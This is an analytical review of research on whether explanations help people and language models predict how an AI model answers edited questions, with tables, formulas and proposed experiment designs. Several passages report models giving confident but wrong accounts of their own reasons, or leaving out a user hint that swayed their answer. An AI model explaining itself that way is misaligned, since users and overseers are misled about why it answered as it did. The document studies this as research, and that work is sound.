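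The "bittersweet" review suggests why knowing one edit that flips a label might not help much. The Decision Boundary method produced "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the model labelled negative. The edited review that participants had to judge was about a "teary" film that was "vibrant with devoid events". Both versions replace "bittersweet" and "rich", which might be a clue, but they use different replacements and make other changes too. A single example doesn't show which of its changes flipped the label. To learn that, people need a general statement about what matters, or several examples that vary one thing at a time.

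Karvonen and colleagues produced explanations with both. In their method, an investigating agent finds an odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. For the function randomNum, the agent reported that neutral parameter names prevent the error, and that changing only "max" or only "min" also removed most of the errors. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, still produced errors 57% of the time. Deleting all the surrounding code made almost no difference, and even a comment explaining what the parameters really did left the error rate at 73%. Someone who had read this report could make a good guess about many edits that the agent never tried.

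The agent gets this information by running experiments, which an ordinary explanation doesn't involve. So the researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to write reports of this kind about their own behaviour. They then gave the reports to five other language models, with no human participants, and had each model predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

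Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the five predictors. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak predictors and made the strong ones worse. The trained models had learned to name specific changes confidently but were often wrong. The strong predictors could already do well by reading the original conversation, so believing a bad explanation could lower their accuracy more, as it does for the person in the calculation who drops from 80% accuracy to 65%. Karvonen and colleagues add that the test may understate what the models learned, since the conversations were long and even a correct explanation often didn't address the particular edit.

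It's hard to guess whether people would behave like the weak predictors or the strong ones. Hong and Roth's volunteers had plenty of room to improve, which makes them seem like the weak ones. But they also had common sense about bowling pins and school lunches, which a confident false statement from the model could have led them to disregard.

A further test shows what went wrong with the smaller model. The researchers gave it stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to each one. In half of the cases, this opinion changed the model's verdict. Before training, the model almost never mentioned the opinion when asked to explain its verdict. After training, it attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. Its explanations were therefore little use,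 before or after training, for predicting whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. The larger model's explanations distinguished the cases better, at 61% and 31%.

The smaller model could learn the distinction when the question was narrower. Karvonen and colleagues trained another copy of it to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. That copy, which had never seen this kind of test during training, said that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of the cases where it wasn't. The untrained copy said "yes" every time. Asking a model about one specific change may therefore be more reliable than asking for a general account of its reasons and working out the consequences, at least if the model has been trained to answer such questions.

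## Language models as stand-in predictors

Karvonen and colleagues used language models to make all the predictions in their test of explanations, as many recent studies do, mainly because models cost less than people. Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers made 1,400 predictions in total, whereas three of the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues each covered about 122,000 combinations of a target model and a follow-up question. A language model also starts afresh on every question, so practice and fatigue don't affect it as they might a volunteer who sees the same items twice.

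Simulation can also help researchers prepare for experiments with people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained small machine-learning models on the information a participant would see, and used the models' accuracy to decide which explanations were worth testing on people. When one explanation did much better than another in the simulation, it also did much better with people. But the researchers meant the method to inform human studies, not to replace them, and they deliberately left out cognitive biases. This is a serious gap for research on answer-consistency bias. A language model may have its own biases, but they won't necessarily match people's.

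### Less repetition after an explanation

Hong and Roth used two language models as predictors, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Each predicted how three target models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3) would answer the seven kinds of follow-up question, with and without an explanation. Hong and Roth tested chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations separately.

With GPT-4's explanations, the repetition rate fell in 26 of 28 conditions, by about 6 percentage points on average. It fell most, by 24 points, when GPT-3.5-turbo read post-hoc explanations before predicting the answers to presupposition flips. Where GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, the rate fell by 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that explanations especially help correct wrong answers.

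On presupposition flips, however, repetition after a wrong answer changed by only −2 to +1 points. A good predictor may have no reason to repeat less here, because a model that gets only the follow-up right gives the same answer twice, as with the question about Mount Fuji.

The large falls in the repetition rate after wrong original answers also depend on which model wrote the explanation. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the three sets of questions written by language models.

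| Target model | Explanation | GPT-3.5-turbo as predictor | GPT-4.1 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought | −22 | −22 |
| GPT-4 | Post-hoc | −28 | −28 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chain-of-thought | −10 | unclear |
| GPT-3.5 | Post-hoc | −11 | −1 |
| Llama-3.3 | Chain-of-thought | −6 | −4 |
| Llama-3.3 | Post-hoc | −30 | +4 |

Post-hoc explanations from GPT-3.5 barely changed how often GPT-4.1 predicted a repeated answer, while those from Llama-3.3 made such predictions slightly more common. Across all seven kinds of question, predictions of repetition after a wrong answer rose in half of the 14 conditions that paired GPT-4.1 with Llama-3.3.

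The published figures for GPT-4.1 reading GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought explanations look like a copying error and are best ignored. Six of the seven rows match the GPT-4 rows to three decimal places, and the seventh matches the row for the other predictor, GPT-3.5-turbo.

Without explanations, GPT-4.1 was right in 84% of its guesses about GPT-4's answers to contextualised questions, but in only 31% of its guesses about Llama-3.3's. Reversing every guess about Llama-3.3 would have given 69% accuracy. Either Llama-3.3 behaves very differently from GPT-4 on these questions or its recorded answers were mixed up.

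### Guessing more often

The volunteers had to answer every question, but the model predictors could abstain. Hong and Roth count abstentions as wrong when they calculate overall accuracy, which makes explanations look more helpful than they were.

GPT-3.5-turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5. Without explanations, it guessed on 44.2% of the questions, and 80.8% of its guesses were right. With chain-of-thought explanations, it guessed on 77.2%, and 85.4% were right. Its accuracy across all questions therefore rose from 35.8% to 65.9%, a gain of 30 percentage points. Most of that gain came from guessing more often, which would have added 27 points even if its guesses had been no better than before.

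The comparison with people would be fairer if the predictor had to guess every time. If it tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would be 0.64 without explanations and 0.77 with them, and the gain would shrink from 0.30 to 0.14. Scoring declined questions this way reduces the gain by half of the rise in the guess rate. Real forced guesses would probably be more accurate than coin tosses, which would reduce the gain further because the predictor declined more questions before it saw the explanations.

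The same thing happened across the seven kinds of question. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, its overall accuracy rose by 16 points on average, but the accuracy of the guesses it made rose by only 2 points. If coin tosses decided the questions it declined, the overall gain would be about 7 points. On contextualised questions, where it had already guessed 96% of the time without explanations, it gained one point.

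The explanations may still have helped, since the questions a predictor declines at first are presumably harder, and answering them without a drop in accuracy is an improvement. But Hong and Roth also use the size of the gain to judge which kinds of question make the best test, and a large gain may only mean that the predictor declined many questions at first. Before seeing the chain-of-thought explanations, GPT-4.1 guessed on only 42.5% of lexical substitutions, which held its overall accuracy to 0.35. The volunteers, who had to guess, scored 0.76 on the same kind of question.

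Abstention also makes the fall in repetition harder to interpret. Hong and Roth define the repetition rate as if every prediction were a yes or a no, and they don't explain how they treated questions that a predictor declined. If they excluded those questions, the two phases cover different questions, and the target model's own repetition rate no longer cancels out.

Suppose a predictor is right every time it guesses. Without explanations, it guesses on 44 of 100 questions, and the target model repeats its answer on 30 of them. With explanations, it guesses on 77, and the target model repeats its answer on 43. The share of the predictor's guesses that predict repetition falls from 68% to 56%, even though it never over-predicted repetition.

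If Hong and Roth counted the declined questions as non-repetitions instead, more guessing would tend to raise the repetition rate, so the falls would be more impressive.

The largest fall in excess repetition, 24 points, comes closest to showing that a model predictor had answer-consistency bias before it saw explanations. It occurred on presupposition flips, where GPT-3.5-turbo got 22% of its guesses wrong before it saw GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and about 16% wrong afterwards. Excess repetition is the share of missed changes minus the share of false changes, so it can't have been lower than −16 points afterwards. If both phases had covered the same questions, it would have started at +8 points or more. But the guess rate rose from 55% to 83%, so the phases may not have covered the same questions, and Hong and Roth report only the changes in repetition, not the levels.

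### Predictors that expect too many changes

Mayne and colleagues looked for the opposite error and found it often. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contained records of real or realistic people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. The 18 target models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five models, four of them also targets, served as predictors, and each made one prediction per pair it received. The instructions described the target as a human expert, so a predictor might read a doctor's verdict on one patient and have to predict the same doctor's verdict on another.

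The table gives the false-change rate, which is how often the predictor predicted a change when the target model repeated its answer. The last two columns give the flip rate the target models would need for the predictor to show any excess repetition.

| Predictor | Accuracy without / with explanation | False-change rate without / with | Flip rate needed, without | Flip rate needed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
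| Qwen3-32B | 65% / 77% | 39% / 20% | 55% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% / 78% | 35% / 18% | 53% | 39% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68% / 80% | 30% / 15% | 47% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% / 83% | 21% / 13% | 47% | 36% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79% / 84% | 17% / 12% | 40% | 33% |

Mayne and colleagues call this a "false-change bias", but false changes alone don't establish a bias in either direction. We also need the flip rate or the share of changes that the predictors missed, and the paper reports neither.

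The accuracy figures narrow things down. With p for the flip rate and F for the false-change rate, as before, false changes make up (1 − p)F of all predictions, and missed changes make up the rest of the errors. Therefore:

excess repetition = error rate − 2(1 − p)F

This is positive only if p is greater than 1 − (error rate)/(2F), which gives the last two columns of the table. For it to be positive for Qwen3-32B without explanations, the target models would have to change more than 55% of their answers.

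A flip rate that high seems unlikely, because paired cases from the six sets of records differed in at most two of their 8 to 13 features. But Mayne and colleagues chose cases with a mix of correct labels, which probably led to more changes than a random choice would have. The published figures show only that the flip rate was at least about 10%. The three smaller predictors most likely predicted too many changes when they had no explanation, but this is less clear for gemini-3-flash.

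If the flip rate were 25%, Qwen3-32B's excess repetition would be −23 points without explanations and about −8 with them. Explanations would raise its missed-change rate from 24% to 31%, but its accuracy would still rise from 65% to 77% because false changes would fall by more. Someone who always predicted a repeat of the first answer would be right 75% of the time, much better than Qwen3-32B without explanations and almost as good as Qwen3-32B with them.

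The direction in which explanations moved the predictions is more certain. When the flip rate was about 55% or lower, explanations made all five predictors choose the original answer more often. But in Hong and Roth's study, explanations usually made predictors choose it less often.

The five predictors may not be directly comparable. The figures for GPT-5 mini and gemini-3-flash come from about 20,000 predictions each and, judging by the counts, seem to cover only the three GPT-5 target models. The smaller predictors may have made more errors partly because they had to predict a wider range of models.

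Some errors were also unavoidable, because each target model answered each question once and might have answered differently on another try. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate how accurate a predictor would be if it always gave the target model's most common answer. Their estimates imply an accuracy of about 94% when the target model is Qwen3-32B and 97% when it is gemma-3-27B-it.

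### Why explanations had opposite effects

The difference is most likely due to the kind of edit. In one of Mayne and colleagues' sample items, a breast cancer patient has a tumour in the upper-right quadrant, and the target model predicts that the cancer won't come back. The follow-up question changes only the quadrant, to the lower left. The target model's explanation discusses the tumour's grade and size and the number of affected lymph nodes, but not the quadrant. This explanation gives a predictor good reason to expect the same answer, whereas the questions alone show only that the tumour's location has changed.

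For this item, the instruction to base the prediction partly on the difference between the two patients may have made the problem worse. A predictor might infer from it that the difference matters, much as a person might assume that a question is repeated for a reason.

Hong and Roth's presupposition flips, by contrast, are meant to remove whatever made the original answer true, so an explanation that states this reason makes a change seem more likely. Explanations could therefore improve accuracy in both studies while moving the repetition rate in opposite directions. If so, the direction reflects the edits more than the explanations.

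The other differences could matter too. Hong and Roth let their predictors decline, while Mayne and colleagues collected a prediction for every pair. The studies also used different predictors, and Mayne and colleagues observed that small open models were especially prone to changing the answer. Nobody seems to have given the same predictors both kinds of question under the same rules, which would show how much each difference contributes.

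Studies also disagree about which kind of explanation works best. Post-hoc and chain-of-thought explanations helped Hong and Roth's predictors about equally. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped more than the models' private reasoning, which was over five times as long. But in Hong and Roth's later study of questions about Wikipedia passages, chain-of-thought explanations raised the accuracy of the predictor, GPT-5-mini, by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4.

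### Answering the question instead of predicting the model

The Wikipedia study also shows that an explanation can help a predictor without revealing much about the target model. In one item, GPT-5-mini had to predict how the target model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. It first predicted a date. It then read the target model's chain of thought, which included the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, and correctly switched to predicting that the model would give no answer. Anyone who read the passage carefully could have noticed the same mismatch.

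Hong and Roth tested whether one model's reasoning helps predict another model's answers. Seeing Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama-3-8B's answers and by an average of 18 points when predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model.

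Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that predictors can do well without any explanation. Their target models sorted texts into categories, for example by deciding whether a short biography described a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. They used Qwen-3.5-9B as the main predictor and repeated the main comparison with three other models of similar size. In the fullest version of the task, the predictor saw 20 texts with the target model's labels and some form of explanation, then predicted the model's labels for 20 new texts.

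The researchers chose the texts so that the target model had labelled half of them wrongly. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Yet Qwen-3.5-9B scored over 70% on several datasets when it was given the task description and category names but no examples of the target model's behaviour. To score that high, it must have matched at least 40% of the target model's mistakes. Presumably some texts mislead different models in the same way, so a language model can predict another model's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

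Explanations usually helped little. Three of the four predictors improved slightly with them, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse. The content of the explanations often made little difference either. For biographies in the dentist category, one method listed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, and another listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against. Average accuracy was 71.2% with both methods.

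Poché and colleagues think the predictors mostly did the sorting task themselves and made only small adjustments for the explanations. Telling the predictors to reproduce the target model's label even if they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. People can also have trouble following such an instruction. In Celar and Byrne's study, participants kept expecting correct decisions from an app that was always wrong.

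Poché and colleagues showed that the obvious remedy, hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", creates a new shortcut. They wrote explanations that only revealed which name belonged to which label, for example that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". These beat all the other explanations of the same type, though they contained nothing about how the target model worked. Once the predictor had the names, it could go back to sorting the texts itself.

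The evidence fits Poché and colleagues' theory but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset with categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor's own judgement is less useful. The predictors were also fairly small and didn't reason step by step. The task used new texts rather than altered versions of old ones, so there was no original answer to repeat.

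The same shortcut could easily affect studies that do have an original answer. If an edit reverses the correct answer, a predictor that answers the follow-up question itself will predict a change whenever the target model was right at first. An explanation that supplies useful facts may help the predictor find the correct answer, and it will then predict repetition less often even if it has learned nothing about the target model.

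Predictors can also miss information that an explanation does contain. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used the written reasoning of two small models to predict how likely each was to give the same answer if the question were run again. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the reasoning as ordinary text, were less accurate than much smaller models trained for the task, each of which started as a copy of the model it was predicting. The trained models also predicted more accurately how the answer would change if part of the question were removed.

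So the reasoning contained information about repetition that two strong predictors failed to use. Levy and colleagues expect people to have the same difficulty, because people also read the words for their ordinary meaning. If a predictor learns nothing from an explanation, the explanation may lack the information or contain it in a form that this predictor can't use.

### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

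To stand in for people in research on answer-consistency bias, a model has to make similar mistakes as well as reach a similar accuracy. Hong and Roth provide the only direct comparison, since their model predictors and volunteers answered some of the same questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions matched the volunteers' 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1's predictions matched an average of 57% of the time both with and without explanations.

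Two predictors answering yes/no questions agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so they can agree this often even if their errors are unrelated. Given how accurate the volunteers and the models were on each kind of question, we'd expect agreement about 55% to 58% of the time with unrelated errors, depending on how we treat the questions the models declined to answer. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures come from the full question sets, but there is little sign that the models were wrong on the same questions as people.

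The models also had difficulty with different questions. The table compares predictions about GPT-4 made without explanations, and counts each question GPT-4.1 declined as a 50/50 guess.

| Kind of follow-up | Volunteers' accuracy | GPT-4.1's accuracy | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
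| Presupposition flip | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Contextualisation | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Scalar adjustment | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Scalar adjustments were the easiest kind for people and the hardest for GPT-4.1, at least with the declined questions scored this way. On presupposition flips, people did worse than chance while GPT-4.1 did fairly well, and the two made opposite predictions about two-thirds of the time. If people's low score there comes from expecting GPT-4 to repeat itself, an experiment that used only GPT-4.1 would have missed that bias.

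Explanations didn't consistently bring the models' predictions closer to people's either. On presupposition flips, GPT-4.1's agreement with the volunteers rose from 34% to 60% once both had explanations, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 35% to 30%. On contextualised questions, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 66% to 48%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 78% to 82%. A researcher using one of these models in place of people would have reached different conclusions about how explanations affect people's predictions, depending on the model.

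## Designs that separate understanding from repetition

Language models are poor substitutes for people here, so only an experiment with human participants can show whether people expect too much repetition and whether explanations help. If the design leaves the result open to several interpretations, adding participants won't settle which one is right. Most of the remedies are simple, but each has a drawback.

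### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study correctly inferred about 80% of the answers they thought they could infer, but they might have done nearly as well without the explanations. Adding a group that sees no explanation would show how much the explanations helped, but it would require twice as many predictions.

Comparing accuracy with and without explanations can reverse a ranking of models. Mayne and colleagues, who used only language models as predictors, found almost the same accuracy with explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 (81.4%) as with those from the small model Gemma 3 4B (81.2%). Without explanations, accuracy was 74.0% for Claude and 70.4% for Gemma. Claude was therefore easier to predict without explanations, but Gemma's explanations improved accuracy more, by 10.8 percentage points compared with 7.4 for Claude's.

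A predictor that starts at 74% also has less room to improve than one that starts at 70%. Mayne and colleagues allow for this with the normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, or a normalised gain of 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations removed every error, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

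A normalised gain of 100% is unattainable in practice because the target model's answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated a maximum of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but they amounted to 46% of the maximum for Qwen and only 38% for Gemma. An explanation could in principle include a warning that the model was undecided, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

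A more serious problem is that the normalised gain can be high when the predictor has learned nothing about which edits matter. Suppose the target model changes its answer on 20% of follow-up questions. Without an explanation, a predictor correctly predicts 70% of the changes but also predicts a change for 40% of the answers that stay the same, so it is right 62% of the time. Suppose it then reads a text that only makes it predict "same" more often, leaving d′ (its ability to tell changed answers from unchanged ones) at 0.78. It now predicts just 47% of the changes, but it wrongly predicts a change for only 20% of the unchanged answers, and its accuracy rises to 73.5%. The normalised gain is 30%, close to the figures for most of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested.

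This example is plausible, since explanations also roughly halved Qwen3-32B's false-change rate when it was a predictor in their study. Without the flip rate, it is unclear how much of the model's gain came from a change in lean.

### Equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers

If the target model had changed half its answers in that example, the same lean towards "same" would have slightly lowered accuracy, from 65% to 64%. This is the main advantage of a balanced set of questions, like the one Hase and Bansal used. With a flip rate of one half, and with H and F again standing for the share of real changes foreseen and the false-change rate:

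accuracy = ½ + (H − F)/2

excess repetition = ½ − (H + F)/2

Accuracy now depends only on the difference between H and F, and excess repetition only on their sum.

Balancing repeated and changed answers makes the experiment less realistic. People who are used to steadier answers have a sensible reason to expect too much repetition. Telling them about the balance removes that reason, but then the experiment no longer measures what they expect by default. Telling only half of them solves this problem. If the informed half stops expecting too much repetition, people were only mistaken about how often the model changes its answer. If the informed half still expects too much, people have a bias that is harder to correct.

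The question set should balance the correct answers as well as the model's answers. If the correct answer changes whenever the model's answer does, people can score perfectly by answering the follow-up question themselves. The set therefore needs cases where both answers change, where neither changes, where only the correct answer changes, and where only the model's answer changes. It also needs equal numbers of original "yes" and "no" answers, because otherwise a tendency to say "yes" could be mistaken for a tendency to expect repetition.

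The strongest current models rarely get easy questions wrong, so it is hard to find cases for all four combinations. Researchers could use harder questions, a weaker model, or dilemmas that have no agreed answer. With dilemmas, each participant's own opinion would take the place of the correct answer.

### The same people or different people

In a before-and-after design, each person predicts an answer, reads the explanation and predicts again. Differences in ability between people cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants. But practice or fatigue can also change accuracy, as may have happened in the bowling-pin study. People may also remember their own first prediction and repeat it, just as they may repeat the model's first answer.

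Another risk is regression to the mean, in which unusually low scores tend to rise on a second try because they were partly due to bad luck. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started above the average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain those gains.

Giving explanations to one group and none to another avoids all these problems. It takes more participants, since one group may happen to be better at predicting.

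A compromise is to give everyone explanations for half of the questions, with a different half for different people, and never to show anyone the same question twice. Each person then serves as their own comparison. But an explanation of one answer can teach something general, for instance that the model takes questions very literally. People could apply that to later questions without explanations, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Separate groups are safer if the budget allows.

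### Forced choices and confidence

If people can decline to answer, an explanation may seem to improve their predictions when it has only made them guess more often, as happened with the language-model predictors. Letting people decline can also make very narrow explanations, such as Anchor's rule about the word "bittersweet", look better than they are. If people answered only when such a rule applied, Anchor might look excellent even though it was useless for most edits. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every question partly for this reason.

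A drawback of forced choices is that someone with no idea still has to pick something, and the original answer is the obvious pick. A confidence rating helps distinguish such guesses from a real belief that the model will repeat itself. Unlike Hong and Roth, researchers should ask for this rating after the prediction, and ask how likely the prediction is to be right.

Two possible predictions and five levels of confidence give a ten-step scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". Researchers can then calculate H and F several times, first counting only the most confident predictions of change, then adding the next most confident, and so on. If d′ is about the same each time, the bell curves of signal detection theory describe the data reasonably well. Researchers can also use the scale to detect a weaker form of the bias, in which people correctly predict a change but with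 too little confidence.

### Asking what people think themselves

A prediction alone doesn't show whether people expect the model to repeat itself or to agree with them, so researchers should also ask participants for their own answer to the follow-up question.

Cases are informative when a person's own answer differs from the model's original one. If someone thinks the reshaped Oscars would work and still predicts "no", they can't be projecting their own opinion onto the model. If they predict "yes", they may be projecting or may have understood the model. To tell which, researchers need questions on which the model disagrees with the participant.

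People who state their own view first may find it harder to set aside when predicting the model's answers, and people who state it right after a prediction may adjust it to match. It is probably best to ask for their views at the end of the session, after all the predictions. By then they may have absorbed some of the model's arguments, so it would help to also collect opinions from a few people who never saw its answers.

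### Does the original answer itself pull people towards it?

None of these measures shows whether seeing the original answer causes people to predict it again. The simplest test is to hide that answer. Mayne and colleagues did something similar to check their main result, giving some language-model predictors only the follow-up question. Predictors that were also given the original question, answer and explanation were still more accurate.

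The improvement was largest for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest target model. It chose the same option for nearly every case in a dataset, so anyone who had seen one of its answers would have been right to predict the same answer again. Hiding the answer removes both this useful evidence and any irrational pull toward repeating it, so a change in people's predictions wouldn't show which removal caused it. Hiding the original question too creates another problem because people no longer know that anything has been edited. A cleaner version would show the original question and hide only the answer.

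In a better test, researchers show different people opposite answers that the model actually gave. Suppose they ask the target model the same question 20 times, and it answers "yes" ten times and "no" ten times. They show a "yes" to a randomly chosen half of the participants and a "no" to the other half. Everyone then predicts the model's answer to the same follow-up question, which the researchers ask in a fresh conversation. The model's answer can't depend on which original answer a participant saw, so the best prediction is the same for both halves.

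In a hypothetical experiment, 62% of the people who saw the model originally answer "yes" predict "yes" for the follow-up, compared with 44% of those who saw "no". Because participants were randomly assigned to the two halves, the original answer must have caused the 18-point gap. Participants predict the answer they saw 62% of the time in the "yes" half and 56% in the "no" half, an average of 59%. Whichever follow-up answer the model gives matches what one half saw, so the model's own average is always 50%. Excess repetition is the difference between these averages, 9 points, which is half the gap.

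Even this gap may be rational, since someone who sees a single "yes" could reasonably infer that the model usually says "yes" and will probably say so again. The researchers should therefore tell participants that the model gave each answer in half of its runs. The answer they see then carries no information about what the model will say next, and any remaining gap is anchoring in the strict sense. Of the designs discussed here, only this one identifies anchoring causally. It resembles the earlier idea of telling the model to answer by coin toss, but here the model gave its answers freely, each with its own explanation.

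Adding those explanations would test whether a persuasive argument widens the gap between people's predictions. A wider gap would show that the explanations had pushed people towards opposite predictions about the same answer, but it wouldn't be pure anchoring, because the two halves would have read different reasons.

Evenly split questions are rare, which is a drawback of this design. In the repeated runs by Mayne and colleagues, the less common answer made up about 6% of Qwen3-32B's responses and 3% of gemma-3-27B-it's. Even if all of those came from evenly split questions, such questions would make up only about 13% of the total for Qwen and 5% for Gemma. People might also react differently to questions the model answers consistently.

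### Swapping the explanation

Any plausible explanation might also help a predictor, by adding context or by tying its expectations to the original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same original answer. If the answers had differed, the new explanation might have argued for the opposite answer, which would be expected to lower accuracy. They also used only predictors from outside the families involved, in case models can interpret text from their own family more easily.

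In Hong and Roth's similar test with Wikipedia passages, Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24 points when predicting Llama itself and 18 when predicting other models. But that comparison changes the target model, and some models are easier to predict with reasoning from any source. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning, for example, helped slightly more in predicting Llama than in predicting Qwen itself. The table makes a fairer comparison by keeping the target fixed and changing the source of the explanation.

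| Study | Target | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with other models' explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues (normalised gain) | GPT-5 family | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| | Qwen 3 family | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| | Gemini 3 family | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| | Claude 4.5 family | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| | Gemma 3 family | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
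| Hong and Roth (percentage points) | Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 87% |
| | Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 92% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 94% |

In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations did best for every model family, with a statistically significant advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points. But about nine-tenths of the gain from explanations remained when they came from a different model, so most of that gain isn't specific to the model being explained.

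This doesn't show that most of the gain comes from repetition. Two models that give the same answer often have the same reasons, so one model's explanation also describes the other. Whose explanation the predictors read matters when the models' reasons differ. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude cited several factors, including low pay, an entry-level job and education. The follow-up question gave the employee more education and more time at the company, and the models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they read the target model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

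An explanation can also help by supplying facts. Hong and Roth's printed predictor prompts contain the questions and the answer but not the Wikipedia passage, so any quotation from the passage could be useful. In one check, they told the predictor that Llama had mainly relied on a certain sentence. This raised accuracy by 16.9 points when an attribution method had picked the sentence, and by 4.5 points when they had picked it at random. Hong and Roth also don't mention matching the models' original answers before swapping their reasoning, so some of the swapped texts may have argued for a different answer.

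Another control could isolate the pull towards the original answer by giving predictors a text about as long as the explanation that confidently restates the answer without giving reasons. If this text improved predictions as much as a real explanation, the reasons would be adding nothing. Both studies used language models as predictors, and people might respond quite differently to such a text.

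### How the choice of questions can create or hide the bias

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if the follow-up questions favour one kind of error. The protocol of Chen and colleagues favours people who predict that the model will repeat its first answer. A language model writes follow-up questions whose answers it can guess from the explanation, and the main measure, precision, leaves out every question whose answer people marked as impossible to infer.

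This makes sense because Chen and colleagues wanted to check whether what an explanation implies is true. But the remaining questions are likely to be very similar to the original. In one example from the instructions, the robot has said that the Palace of Westminster can't tell time because it is a building, and the follow-up question is whether the White House can. The original answer is also the right prediction in five of the seven examples. If the same proportion held for the study's questions, someone who always repeated the original answer would be right 71% of the time.

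The filter could then remove the evidence of bias. Suppose the model changes its answer on 40 of 100 follow-up questions, and people mark 45 of the 100 as impossible to infer, including 28 of those 40. Always predicting a repeated answer would be right on 60% of the full set but 78% of the 55 questions that remain, because the filter has removed most of the changes that people might have missed.

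The filter also prevents a fair comparison with a group that sees no explanation, because that group would mark different questions as impossible. All participants should answer the same questions. To find out which questions an explanation covers, researchers can ask a separate group of raters, then analyse the covered questions by themselves.

Presupposition flips have the opposite effect. Because they are designed to reverse the answer, a person with a realistic idea of how rarely models change their answers will seem biased towards repetition.

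The choice of questions can even make explanations look harmful. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) studied questions that contained a hint. One asked whether the sentence "Zack Greinke struck out" was plausible, and the user added that they liked the option "implausible". For some tests, the researchers kept only the questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The models seldom mentioned the hint in their explanations, so most of the explanations for these questions left out the hint that had changed the answer.

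With a language model as the predictor, the normalised gain was −8% for Qwen3.5-9B (95% confidence interval −24% to 4%) and −19% for Gemma-4-12B (−36% to −6%). Mayne and colleagues, who used ordinary records and didn't select for hidden influences, found positive gains for all 18 of their target models. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B as the target, the normalised gain also depended on the questions, falling as they allowed the two cases to differ in more features.

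No single set of questions is neutral, so an experiment on answer-consistency bias should mix edits that look important with edits that look trivial, and each kind should include some that change the answer and some that don't. Someone who judges only by how important an edit looks will then predict some changes that don't happen and miss some that do, while someone who favours repetition will mostly err by missing changes.

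### An experiment that would answer the question

In a study that combines these choices, researchers would first write several hundred pairs of yes/no questions and ask a current model each question 20 times. They would keep 160 pairs where the model answered each question the same way in at least 18 of its 20 runs. These would include 40 pairs for each of the four combinations of whether the correct answer changes between the two questions and whether the model's answer changes. The researchers would also keep about 20 pairs where the model was evenly split on the original question.

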